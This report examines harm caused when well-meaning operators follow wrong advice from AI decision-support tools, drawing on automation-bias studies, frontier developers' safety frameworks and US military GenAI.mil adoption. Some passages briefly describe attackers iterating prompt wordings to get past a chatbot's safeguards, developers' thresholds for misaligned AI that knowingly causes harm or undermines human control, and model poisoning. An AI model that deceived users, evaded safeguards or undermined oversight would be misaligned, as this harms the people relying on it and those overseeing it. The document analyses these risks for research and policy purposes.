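# Harm from Well-Meaning Operators of AI Decision-Support Tools

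## What AI-assisted operator error is and how it is measured

According to *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East in the spring of 2026 because of a false, AI-assisted intelligence report. This is an example of AI-assisted operator error, in which a person consults software, the software gives a wrong answer or none, and the person acts accordingly without meaning any harm. The software is a decision-support tool, which recommends, ranks, flags or summarises while a person formally decides. Examples include prescribing alerts and lists of possible face matches. The operator is whoever uses the output to decide or to advise the person who decides.

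AI-assisted operator error occurs when a tool errs and the person using it does not catch the error, which makes it hard to classify. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written for governments, sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, with no separate heading for operator error. The tool's error belongs with unreliable systems, under malfunctions, and the person's failure to catch it is closer to the loss of human autonomy, under systemic risks.

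### Who the operator is

The people who use these tools differ in what they intend, what they know and what they have permission to do.

| User | Intent | Knowledge | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained operator | To do the job | Knows the job and has had instruction in the tool, but may still misjudge where it fails | Uses the tool for its approved purpose |
| Undertrained operator | To do the job | Lacks instruction or practice that the tool or the task requires | Usually has permission |
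| Curious operator | To try the tool out, with no wish to harm | Anything from slight to expert | Goes beyond their training, task or authority |
| Malicious user | To cause harm | Anything from slight to expert | An outsider, or an insider with full access |

An ordinary operator is a well-meaning user who is competent in the job but doesn't have a good idea of when the tool fails. The term includes undertrained operators and many trained ones, since a person can pass a course on using a tool and still not know which cases it gets wrong.

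The rows overlap. Bainbridge (1983) pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* that a skilled controller who has spent long enough only watching a machine may have become unskilled. A software update can also make a skilled operator unskilled overnight if it changes where the tool fails. It is often unclear whether an operator is authorized to use a tool. An analyst who tries a public chatbot on a work problem is a curious operator if the rules forbid it, but perhaps only an undertrained one if the rules do not cover it and the supervisor does not mind. Intent is the hardest to establish afterwards, because someone who wanted the harm can always claim to have trusted the machine. One event can also involve two kinds of user, as when an attacker plants false data and a conscientious operator acts on the result.

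### Errors of action and errors of silence

Researchers classify operators' mistakes by what the tool did. A commission error is acting on the tool's wrong advice, and an omission error is missing a problem because the tool did not flag it.

The classic example of a commission error comes from a 1992 flight-simulator experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, in which an automated checklist told pilots facing an engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, report that 75% of the pilots complied, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. Their example of an omission error is a pilot who lets the aircraft drift from its planned altitude because the autopilot gives no alert, although the altimeter shows the discrepancy. Lyell and colleagues (2017), in *Automation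 bias in electronic prescribing*, found both kinds of error among medical students using a simulated prescribing system with planted faults. The students overlooked dangerous prescriptions that the system failed to flag, and they acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, which is why hospitals want such systems.

A second set of terms describes the person's response. Over-reliance is accepting the tool's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. Appropriate reliance is accepting right output and rejecting wrong output, which requires the person to tell the two apart. Under-reliance gets less attention but has its own literature, much of it under the name "algorithm aversion". People who have seen an algorithm err sometimes abandon it even where it outperforms them. A remedy that only makes operators suspicious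 of all output therefore replaces over-reliance with under-reliance.

Automation bias is narrower than over-reliance. It is the tendency to favour automated output over contrary evidence or one's own checking, so it requires some contrary evidence for the operator to neglect. Jovchevski and colleagues count only information that someone with the expertise the role requires could recognise as contradicting the tool. They exclude evidence that the operator could reach only with unreasonable effort. On their account, a pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction that no instrument contradicts has made a commission error without automation bias. They also exclude operators whose workload left no time to check, which moves responsibility from the operator to whoever set the pace of work.

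### How the idea developed

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about industrial process plants and flight decks. She argued that designers tend to see the human operator as unreliable, automate whatever they can and leave the operator to do the rest. Much of what is left is monitoring, which people are bad at. She cited vigilance experiments in which even highly motivated observers could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Making operators keep a log did not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

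Bainbridge's deeper objection, which would hold even for an operator who never tired, is that a company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, the person can judge only whether the result looks acceptable. She called this checking "an impossible task". She added that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because they rarely need anyone to step in and their operators get little practice.

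Mosier and Skitka (1996) established the term "automation bias" in the literature. They studied aids that advise a person who then decides, rather than controllers that mostly run by themselves until someone intervenes. *Humans and Automation* (Parasuraman and Riley, 1997) sorted the ways people handle automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Its "misuse" means over-reliance and involves no ill will, whereas in current AI policy the word usually refers to criminals and attackers. "Disuse" corresponds to under-reliance. "Abuse" means that designers and managers automate a job without regard for the effect on human performance. Parasuraman and Riley held that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, so the argument that the organisation is at fault is nearly thirty years old.

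*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) explains two failures by operators in terms of trust. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course until it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and lost the benefit of them. If both are failures of trust, the goal is to match operators' trust to what the system can do, rather than simply to increase it.

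In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey treated automation bias and complacency, meaning slack monitoring, as related responses to overtrust. They also listed conditions that make the bias worse, such as using tools that recommend a specific action instead of supporting the analysis, or that don't indicate confidence case by case. Lyell and Coiera (2017), in *Automation bias and verification complexity*, reviewed the studies and found that the bias also occurs when people do a single task, typically a diagnostic one in which checking the answer is laborious. Human-factors researchers had long assumed that the cause was divided attention, as with a pilot who flies, navigates and talks at once. The 2017 review extended the idea to the work of radiologists and analysts.

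### Mental shortcut or excess trust

Jovchevski and colleagues, at Delft University of Technology, distinguish two explanations in the research for why a competent person would make a mistake by following a machine.

One explanation for automation bias is that operators use the tool's advice as a mental shortcut. A ready-made answer saves them the effort of looking for evidence, even if they don't think the machine is especially clever. The other explanation is overtrust. Operators who think the system is more reliable than it is may look at the contrary evidence, understand it and follow the system anyway. The Delft researchers call following the tool without checking weak automation bias, which they regard as negligence. They call following it after seeing the evidence against it strong automation bias, which they regard as deference.

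An experiment by Skitka and colleagues (2000) supports the shortcut explanation, in which the bias comes from saving effort. Belief in the superiority of computers was only weakly related to commission errors. Their earlier work had found a strong relation, but the relevant data there were easy to see. They concluded that effort matters more than belief when evidence takes work to find. The students in the prescribing experiment also looked up less of the information that could have exposed the bad advice. However, Lyell and colleagues found that neither harder tasks nor interruptions increased the bias, which fits this explanation less well because both should make people save more effort.

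The evidence for overtrust comes from people who had already reached their own judgement. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) asked participants in a game to predict whether a partner would cooperate, then showed them advice labelled as coming from either an AI or an expert. Among those who had judged the partner very likely to opt out, 6% of the control group cooperated, compared with 44% of those given AI-labelled advice to cooperate. Expert-labelled advice made no significant difference. In January 2026, researchers at the Wharton business school found a similar effect with large language models and named it "cognitive surrender". According to Defense One (2026), users relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers also found that people spent less and less time scrutinising the answers, as the shortcut account predicts, so the two mechanisms probably operate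 together.

A sceptic can object that strong automation bias is often not a bias, because someone unsure of their own answer may be right to defer to a tool with a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues reply with the example of a loan officer who hesitantly judges an applicant creditworthy and knows that the scoring system saw too few people with irregular incomes, but still accepts its "high risk" label because it is usually accurate. The officer had a specific reason to discount the tool in this case. The reply works for that officer, but it is less convincing for the typical operator, who doesn't know where the tool is weak.

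Each account suggests a different remedy. If people are saving effort, the fix is to make checking easier or give them more reason to do it, by cutting the workload, putting the contrary evidence on the same screen, or holding operators responsible for accuracy. Skitka's group found that accountability for accuracy or overall performance reduced both commission and omission errors. If people trust the tool too much, the remedy has to act on their trust in the particular case, because showing the evidence more clearly will not be enough when they have already seen and discounted it. The Delft researchers favour software that challenges the user's reasoning or displays findings that fit a diagnosis other than the tool's. Explaining the tool may not help. In a 2002 experiment by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, participants who learned why an automated aid might err came to trust it more, even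 though they knew it had made twice as many errors as they had.

### Counting the switches

To measure over-reliance, an experimenter needs to know what the participant would have done without the tool. Usually, the experimenter records the participant's unaided answer to a case, then shows the tool's advice, which is deliberately wrong in some cases, and asks for a final answer. Changing a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice is called a harmful switch, and changing a wrong answer to a right one after right advice is called a helpful switch.

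The first answer matters because agreement alone doesn't show that the operator relied on the tool. If a doctor and a tool both say "benign" and the lump is malignant, the doctor may have deferred to the tool or made the same mistake independently. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively, 20 of which used this answer-first design.

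In a pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), 28 trained experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, with and without AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, they dropped their own assessment for the AI's. Twenty-nine of those switches improved the estimate, and 38 replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. The reported automation bias rate of 7% is the 38 harmful switches divided by all 560 assisted estimates. As a share of the 67 switches, however, the harmful ones make up 57%, so deferring to the AI did harm slightly more often than it helped. This is some evidence against the sceptic's view that such deference is prudent. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

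This design may understate over-reliance. Making people commit to an answer first is a form of cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes the user think before accepting advice, so a tool that displays its advice at once may produce more over-reliance than the laboratory finds. Planted errors can also reduce over-reliance in the laboratory. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a system's failure rate to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it, and an experiment that packs many wrong answers into an hour risks the same effect. Another weakness is that 20 of the 22 experiments tested lay people or crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI.

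Some researchers instead compare separate groups, one with the faulty tool and one without, as the 1992 cockpit study did. This avoids forcing participants to give a first answer, but it cannot show which individuals changed their minds. Others record how participants check information. *Check the box!* (2023), an experiment on choosing job candidates, logged time, clicks and pages visited. Such logs help distinguish people who never looked at the information from those who looked and still deferred to the tool, but they need careful interpretation. Participants warned about system errors spent less time on average than the control group on one level of the candidate information (121 seconds against 234) and more on its details (74 seconds against 48). Times varied widely within both groups.

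### Why trust ratings will not do

Many studies use a trust questionnaire, which is much cheaper than observing reliance, but trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and one can be high when the other is low. Raees and Papangelis note that people may rate a system highly simply because it agrees with them, and that others rely on a system they do not much trust because they have to. In one survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many respondents did not think risk-assessment tools were particularly reliable at predicting behaviour, but preferred to use them because the tools lowered the personal and professional risk of a decision. A trust questionnaire would have classed these respondents as sceptical and therefore unlikely to over-rely on the tools.

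Confidence ratings can be misleading. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked through difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. With the AI, they felt more confident and found the work easier, even when a correct answer became an incorrect one, so nothing they felt would have warned them of the error. Their confidence rose without justification in about a third of cases.

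An overall trust rating also cannot show how well someone judges individual cases. Someone who rates their trust in a 95%-accurate tool at 95% is perfectly calibrated by that measure, but may still accept every one of the tool's errors.

### A worked example

In an invented example, a person decides 1,000 cases, each with two possible answers. The person alone would answer 850 correctly, and the AI answers 950 correctly. The person alone would correctly answer 40 of the 50 cases the AI gets wrong. With the AI's advice, the person correctly answers 931 of the 950 cases the AI gets right and 15 of the 50 it gets wrong. The person never changes an answer the AI agrees with.

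| Person alone | AI advice | Final answer | Cases | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 810 | Agreement, no effect |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 121 | Helpful switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 19 | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 15 | Person holds firm |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 25 | Harmful switch |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Shared error |

Total errors fall from 150 to 54. The tool prevents 121 errors but leads to 25 new ones, in other cases that would have gone right without it. The operator and the AI together get 946 cases right, slightly fewer than the 950 the AI gets right alone. With perfectly appropriate reliance, the only remaining errors would have been the ten cases that both get wrong on their own.

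The same 25 harmful switches can be reported as very different rates. They are 2.5% of all cases, 14% of the 180 cases in which the person and the AI at first disagreed (the denominator Raees and Papangelis use for over-reliance), and 62.5% of the 40 cases in which the person started out right and the AI was wrong. A looser count would add the ten shared errors and report that the person accepted wrong advice in 35 of 50 cases, or 70%. All of these figures are correct, but comparing the 2.5% from one study with the 70% from another would not show which operators were more careless.

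Of this person's 146 switches to the AI's answer, 121 helped and 25 did harm, so deferring was a good policy overall, unlike in the pathology experiment. The table does not show whether the harmful switches were careless. That depends on whether those cases contained a clue, such as an odd lab value or an inconsistent date, that would have let a competent person see that the advice was wrong.

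## The case for putting malicious users first

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, by which route, and how likely and severe the harm is. The main reason to put malicious users first in one is that they would pick the cases that matter most. In the worked example, by contrast, the 25 harmful switches occurred wherever the tool happened to be weak, and some of those cases would have mattered little.

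### Why intent matters

Suppose a chatbot normally refuses to help with weapons, but one wording of the request in 100,000 gets past its safeguards. An honest user will probably never type that wording and would have no use for the answer. An attacker can have a program try new wordings until one works, then reuse or share it. The average failure rate is therefore a poor guide to what an attacker can get, even if it reasonably predicts what honest users will encounter.

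Attackers also adapt. When an AI company blocks one method of getting dangerous instructions, the people who want them look for another. Some doctors will ignore a new warning on a hospital's prescribing screen, but they won't study it for a way to give the wrong dose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its framework for catastrophic risks, says the company expects to keep meeting the standard it recommends for chemical and biological weapons, but declines to guarantee this, citing "continually adaptive attackers".

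Honest mistakes are easier to catch because usually nobody is trying to hide them. A wrong prescription is in the patient's record, where a pharmacist can question it, and the doctor will normally correct it before much harm is done. Honest users also report faults, while an attacker who finds one has a strong reason to keep it secret. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists user feedback as one of the ways the company detects safety incidents.

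As AI improves, malicious users may come to cause more harm relative to well-meaning operators, because a more accurate tool gives honest operators fewer wrong recommendations but gives attackers more capable help. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for making AI systems follow human goals plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They are writing about future systems with general intelligence, not today's decision-support tools.

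The argument is weakest where it assumes that someone will notice an honest mistake. The clinicians in the eye-case study felt more confident even when the AI had led them from a correct answer to a wrong one, and a person in that position would not know to report a mistake. Some honest mistakes, such as a strike on the wrong building, also cannot be reversed. Malicious and well-meaning users are not entirely separate groups either, since some attackers work through careless operators.

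### What the developers' thresholds cover

The safety frameworks of the leading AI developers have the same priorities. These frameworks set thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model could do severe harm without extra safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Besides the two already mentioned, current frameworks include OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which governs Google DeepMind's models.

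| Document | Harms covered | How bad the harm must be | Place for well-meaning users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Known and novel chemical or biological weapons, sabotage by AI, automated research | Catastrophic, such as existential threats | None |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, version 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None |
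| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, loss of control over AI | Includes single incidents with over 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage | A mention of accidents |
| Google, version 3.1, April 2026 | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, manipulation, automated AI research, AI that undermines human control | Severe, with a lower "significant" level for some risks | None |

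For known types of weapon, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong case that its products will not make individual users and small teams significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Taken literally, this includes accidents, but the measures Anthropic expects are aimed at deliberate harm. They include preventing theft of the model, detecting violations of the usage policy, and resisting jailbreaks, which are tricks that make a model ignore its rules. A laboratory worker who follows bad advice in good faith does not need a jailbreak and may not be violating the usage policy.

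OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has separate safeguards for malicious users and for misaligned models that cause the harm autonomously. One safeguard against malicious users is trust-based access, which limits a capability to people who will not use it for the harm in question. Vetting can keep attackers out, but it does not show whether the people it admits can tell when the model is wrong. A trusted expert with wider access might do more damage by mistake.

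Google defines misuse as harm caused by "threat actors". Its threshold for harmful manipulation comes closest to covering ordinary operators, because it concerns models that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. If such a model deceived an official, the official would be a well-meaning user acting on false information. The threshold would not cover an official who believed a tool's ordinary mistake.

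The only explicit reference to accidents is in OpenAI's governance framework, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and EU law. The framework's category for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks includes "attacks or accidents", but the examples centre on malicious actors and weapons.

These priorities seem likely to last. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The part on public release in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published that November, is still about "misuse and misalignment at scale".

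### Where DeepMind puts mistakes

Researchers at Google DeepMind have given an explicit reason for paying less attention to mistakes. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) consider how to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that at least matches the top 1% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. They divide the risks into four areas.

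- **Misuse:** the user intentionally instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
- **Mistakes:** the AI "produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm", unaware that they would have bad effects against the developer's intent.
- **Structural risks:** harm arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour or one system would not have prevented it.

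Their example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and overloads a transmission line because it does not know the line needs maintenance. The AI makes this mistake without any human operator taking part.

Shah and colleagues leave mistakes out of the rest of the paper because mistakes involve no adversary. In their view, standard safety engineering, such as testing, should work as well against AI mistakes as against human ones, and it has made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely. They concede that this is partly because they count harm as severe only if it significantly harms humanity. They recommend four precautions: making the AI more capable, keeping it out of situations with extreme stakes, releasing it in stages, and using "shields" that verify that its actions are safe.

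Harm done by a user whom a tool has misled does not fit neatly into any of the four areas. It is not misuse, because the user did not intend harm. "Mistakes" is the nearest fit, but a decision-support tool does not cause harm directly, since a person has to act on its recommendation. If the AI knew its confident answer was wrong, the harm would count as misalignment, although the operator would have seen the same screen and made the same decision. If understaffing and a badly designed approval process also contributed, it might be a structural risk. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their areas overlap and do not cover everything. They grouped risks that have similar remedies, so the omission matters mainly if misled operators need a remedy of their own.

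In decision support, the safeguard against AI errors is often the operator who checks the output, and Bainbridge objected that people are poorly placed to check a machine that outperforms them. The hospital or army that buys the tool also decides whether to use it when the stakes are extreme, and armies want targeting tools for exactly those situations. Standard safety engineering may still work, but someone has to apply it to the person and the tool together.

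### Whether AI makes novices dangerous

The case for putting malicious users first also depends on AI giving them abilities they would otherwise lack. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a physical laboratory, with real AI models and volunteers standing in for malicious novices. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

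The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI, and the models ran without the safety classifiers that normally screen dangerous requests. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

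Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did better at growing cells, where 69% succeeded against 55%, but this narrowly missed significance. The researchers broke four of the tasks into a total of 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were reached by a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly hindered people or helped them considerably.

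The trial does not rule out that AI helps novices. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. However, the participants' conditions were in some ways easier than a real attacker's. The researchers gave them an equipped laboratory and the materials, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because models keep improving and people keep getting better at using them.

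The reasons for the failures are also relevant to ordinary operators. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise a bad answer or ask a useful follow-up question. A would-be attacker who lacks this knowledge is no better than an undertrained operator at noticing the tool's errors, though in the attacker's case those errors protect the public.

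Newer assessments make the danger look greater, but they measure what models can do rather than harm that has occurred. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is weaker evidence of danger than tests showing that the models would give such help.

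The premise that malice plus AI leads to severe harm has stronger support for cyberattacks than for biology. According to Bengio and colleagues, criminals and state-associated groups already use AI tools in their operations. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming model Astra might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold. A model can reach that threshold by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention. The novices in the biology trial had to carry out the AI's instructions by hand and often failed, whereas an attacker whose AI can run the whole operation needs much less skill.

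### Low priority or limited scope

The developers' frameworks may leave out ordinary operators because the frameworks are rules for companies that build models. Anthropic can limit what its model will do, but it does not set a radiologist's workload or decide who has to confirm an intelligence report. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also each say they have other policies or practices for risks outside their frameworks. If that is the reason, the omission is not evidence that the companies consider ordinary operators a small risk.

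OpenAI's treatment of persuasion supports this. The company removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not meet the definition of severe harm, and added that many of the problems needed societal solutions. Yet harmful manipulation is one of the four categories in OpenAI's governance framework. Whether OpenAI includes persuasion in a document evidently depends on the document's purpose as well as on how much harm persuasion could do.

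The objection works less well against the DeepMind paper, because Shah and colleagues believe that severe harm from AI mistakes is significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. But their judgement covers only single incidents large enough to harm humanity. It leaves open whether mistakes do more damage overall through many smaller incidents.

Even if the omission is only a matter of scope, it affects what developers measure. OpenAI tests whether a model has reached a threshold by trying to find the most that an adversary could get out of it, using the strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses. That test is sensible for attackers, but it does not measure how often a conscientious nurse would believe the model when it was wrong.

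## The case for giving ordinary operators equal weight

Most organisations have far more employees trying to do their jobs than attackers trying to subvert their software. The employees already have access to the tools and the authority to act on what they read, so they can cause harm without defeating a safeguard. They show no hostile intent for a monitor to detect, and when many of them use one model, they can all make the same mistake. Together, these points support giving ordinary operators as much weight in a threat model as malicious users.

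The sources closest to this position make weaker claims. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, call automation bias critical but "often overlooked". They want organisations to give the human and technical sides of AI "equal consideration". Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, argues that the behaviour of the people working with AI may be a bigger risk than misaligned AI. In March 2026, Defense One called worse human judgement a deeper danger than autonomous weapons. None of these sources compares ordinary operators with malicious users, so the claim that the two deserve equal weight needs its own support.

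### Access and authority

Suppose an intelligence analyst asks a chatbot what a ship is carrying. A careful analyst and a careless one would type the same question, and a misuse filter would rightly let both through. The analysts differ only in what they do with the answer, which the AI company usually cannot see.

The number of users also matters. A mistake that occurs once in 100,000 answers will probably never affect a particular user, but it will occur about five times a day if 500,000 people each ask one question a day. A large workforce therefore comes across rare failures without looking for them.

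How much harm an operator's mistake causes depends on the operator's authority. In 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency sent the public a false warning of an incoming ballistic missile. Kahn and colleagues trace the error to drop-down menus that did not clearly distinguish the options. No AI was involved. An outsider would have had to break into the system to send the same warning.

Expertise only partly protects against over-reliance. Kahn and colleagues argue that even the most experienced and knowledgeable users can over-rely on a badly designed system. They cite Jon McNeill, then president of Tesla, who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016. McNeill wrote that he had become so comfortable that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, and admitted that this was "not a recommended use". The comparison with decision support is loose, because Autopilot steers the car rather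 than advising the driver, but McNeill clearly knew he was breaking a rule.

Keating applies the argument to nuclear weapons. He suggests that people who want a human in the loop imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of a US missile launch was false. But the human could just as easily be someone who believes the computer, like the analyst behind the false report on the Chinese ship.

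### When everyone uses the same model

Organisations often guard against mistakes by having several people consider the same question. This works best if their errors are independent. In an invented example, three analysts each have a 5% chance of misidentifying a cargo. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong about once in 8,000 cases. If they all believe a chatbot that gives them the same wrong answer in 5% of cases, all three will be wrong once in 20. Their commander might take their agreement as confirmation.

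One real case of shared error involved accounting software rather than AI. The UK Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters, who run local branches, because the faulty software showed money missing. Someone looking at one branch could reasonably suspect theft, but across hundreds of branches a software fault was much more likely. Kahn and colleagues point out that people still trusted the system despite substantial evidence against it.

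A default setting can have a similar effect. DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) quotes a defence official who described one in GenAI.mil, the US military's platform for commercial AI models. When the platform launched in December 2025, its Gemini model appeared to draw on saved web content unless the user turned this off. The official thought the average user would not know to look for the setting. Two offices could therefore rely on the same bad web page without realising it.

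Using several models should reduce the problem if they make different mistakes and the operator consults more than one, but an operator who already believes the first answer has little reason to seek another. Fortune (2026) quoted Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research and engineering chief, as wanting all the leading suppliers because "I need redundancy". GenAI.mil now also offers ChatGPT and Grok, which, according to the Air Force Personnel Center's *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, lets users get a second and third opinion.

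Michael's other worry about depending on one supplier was that a rogue developer might poison the model. A threat model that lists this risk only under malicious users leaves out the honest operators, who are best placed to notice the poisoning.

Shared tools may also make their users think alike. Morteza Dehghani, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Defense One that language models favour linear reasoning. This can discourage experienced analysts from using the intuitive methods that help them spot rare exceptions. If Dehghani is right, the analysts most able to catch a shared error would become less likely to do so.

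### How US defence policy raises exposure

About 80,000 people in the US defence department used generative AI when the second Trump administration took office, according to James Mazol, a senior research official there. By September 2026, 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million used it nearly every day, according to *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026). *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) gave a higher official figure that same month.

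These figures overstate the danger, because much of the early use was administrative. Service members told DefenseScoop that they used the platform for emails, award packages and performance reviews. But an infantry corporal also used it to help write standard operating procedures for his company. He stressed the need to check the output, since any mistake he missed could have become an instruction to everyone in the company. Mazol said the department would extend the models to its secret and top-secret networks, which will probably raise the stakes.

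Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, set out the policy in an AI strategy memo of 9 January 2026 for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the defence department. He promised to give all three million personnel access to leading models "at all classification levels". In the department's announcement, he said the strategy would "unleash experimentation".

Hegseth's main argument is that military AI is a race. He writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Delay is a disadvantage in war, since a commander who decides sooner may strike first or move troops out of danger. The memo refers to "adversaries" without naming China, but other officials do name it. According to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, which summarises CNN's reporting, they say the country must not fall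 behind if it must one day fight China or another adversary. In September, the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls to slow AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach".

Hegseth also wants the military to learn by using AI. Operators would try the tools in the field, give feedback within days and receive quick updates. This is a reasonable way to help undertrained operators, because they need practice and no classroom course can anticipate everything a unit will try. However, through practice, people learn only about the errors they notice. Kahn and colleagues cite studies of driver-assistance systems in which drivers who learned only by experience could misunderstand or misuse the system after just a few encounters.

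Other parts of the strategy make this kind of learning harder. Hegseth wants the department to be able to deploy new models within 30 days of their public release, and each new model may fail in different places from the last. He also requires AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", which would prevent a developer from forbidding a lawful task that it thinks its model does badly. An Anthropic official told Defense One that the company's chief worry was that it had not validated its model for compiling target lists, so Anthropic evidently worries about well-meaning users, though it does so outside its framework.

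### What training came with the tools

The public text of the strategy sets no training requirement for users. Its section on talent is mostly about hiring and keeping technical staff. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) promised free training to all employees, but a week after the launch, the official who described the web setting told DefenseScoop that "no training whatsoever" had been provided. A senior enlisted leader in the Air Force made the same complaint and decided not to use the platform for now.

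Requirements have since appeared piecemeal. The Marine Corps told all Marines to complete a 45-minute online course by 31 December 2026, more than a year after the launch (Marine Corps Times, *Marines mandate servicewide AI training by year's end*, 2026). The course is meant to promote awareness rather than technical expertise. In November, Vincent reported a stronger requirement, but only for cybersecurity staff (*Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*, 2026). A defence intelligence training board was still working on "very basic" requirements in December (Graham, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*, 2026).

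The department was cutting compulsory training generally during this period. In *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025), for example, the Department of War told officials to relax the required frequency of cybersecurity training. Oversight was also thin. Oliverio's *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) reports that the Pentagon office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

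In the meantime, much of the burden falls on users. The Marine Corps' *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance* requires personnel to critically evaluate and verify anything from GenAI.mil before using it officially, and holds them accountable for what they produce. This makes users responsible for accepting a bad answer but doesn't help them recognise one.

### Whether small errors add up to a catastrophe

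One objection is that the number of ordinary operators is a weak reason to give them equal weight. A million badly written performance reviews will never do as much harm as one engineered virus, and the developers' frameworks address harms on the scale of the virus.

A small mistake can still cause great harm. Misidentifying a ship's cargo is an ordinary factual error, but US military planes were in the air before anyone discovered it. Keating warns that similar errors between the United States and China could cause a world war. Small harms can also accumulate when many people use one product. US road-safety regulators found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse of Tesla's Autopilot apparently played a role. Those drivers were members of the public, and most presumably meant no harm.

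The critic still has a point, because these deaths are far fewer than the thousands in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, but it is unclear how much AI contributed. The Chinese ship incident supports both sides, since an honest mistake nearly caused a military confrontation, but another analyst caught it in time.

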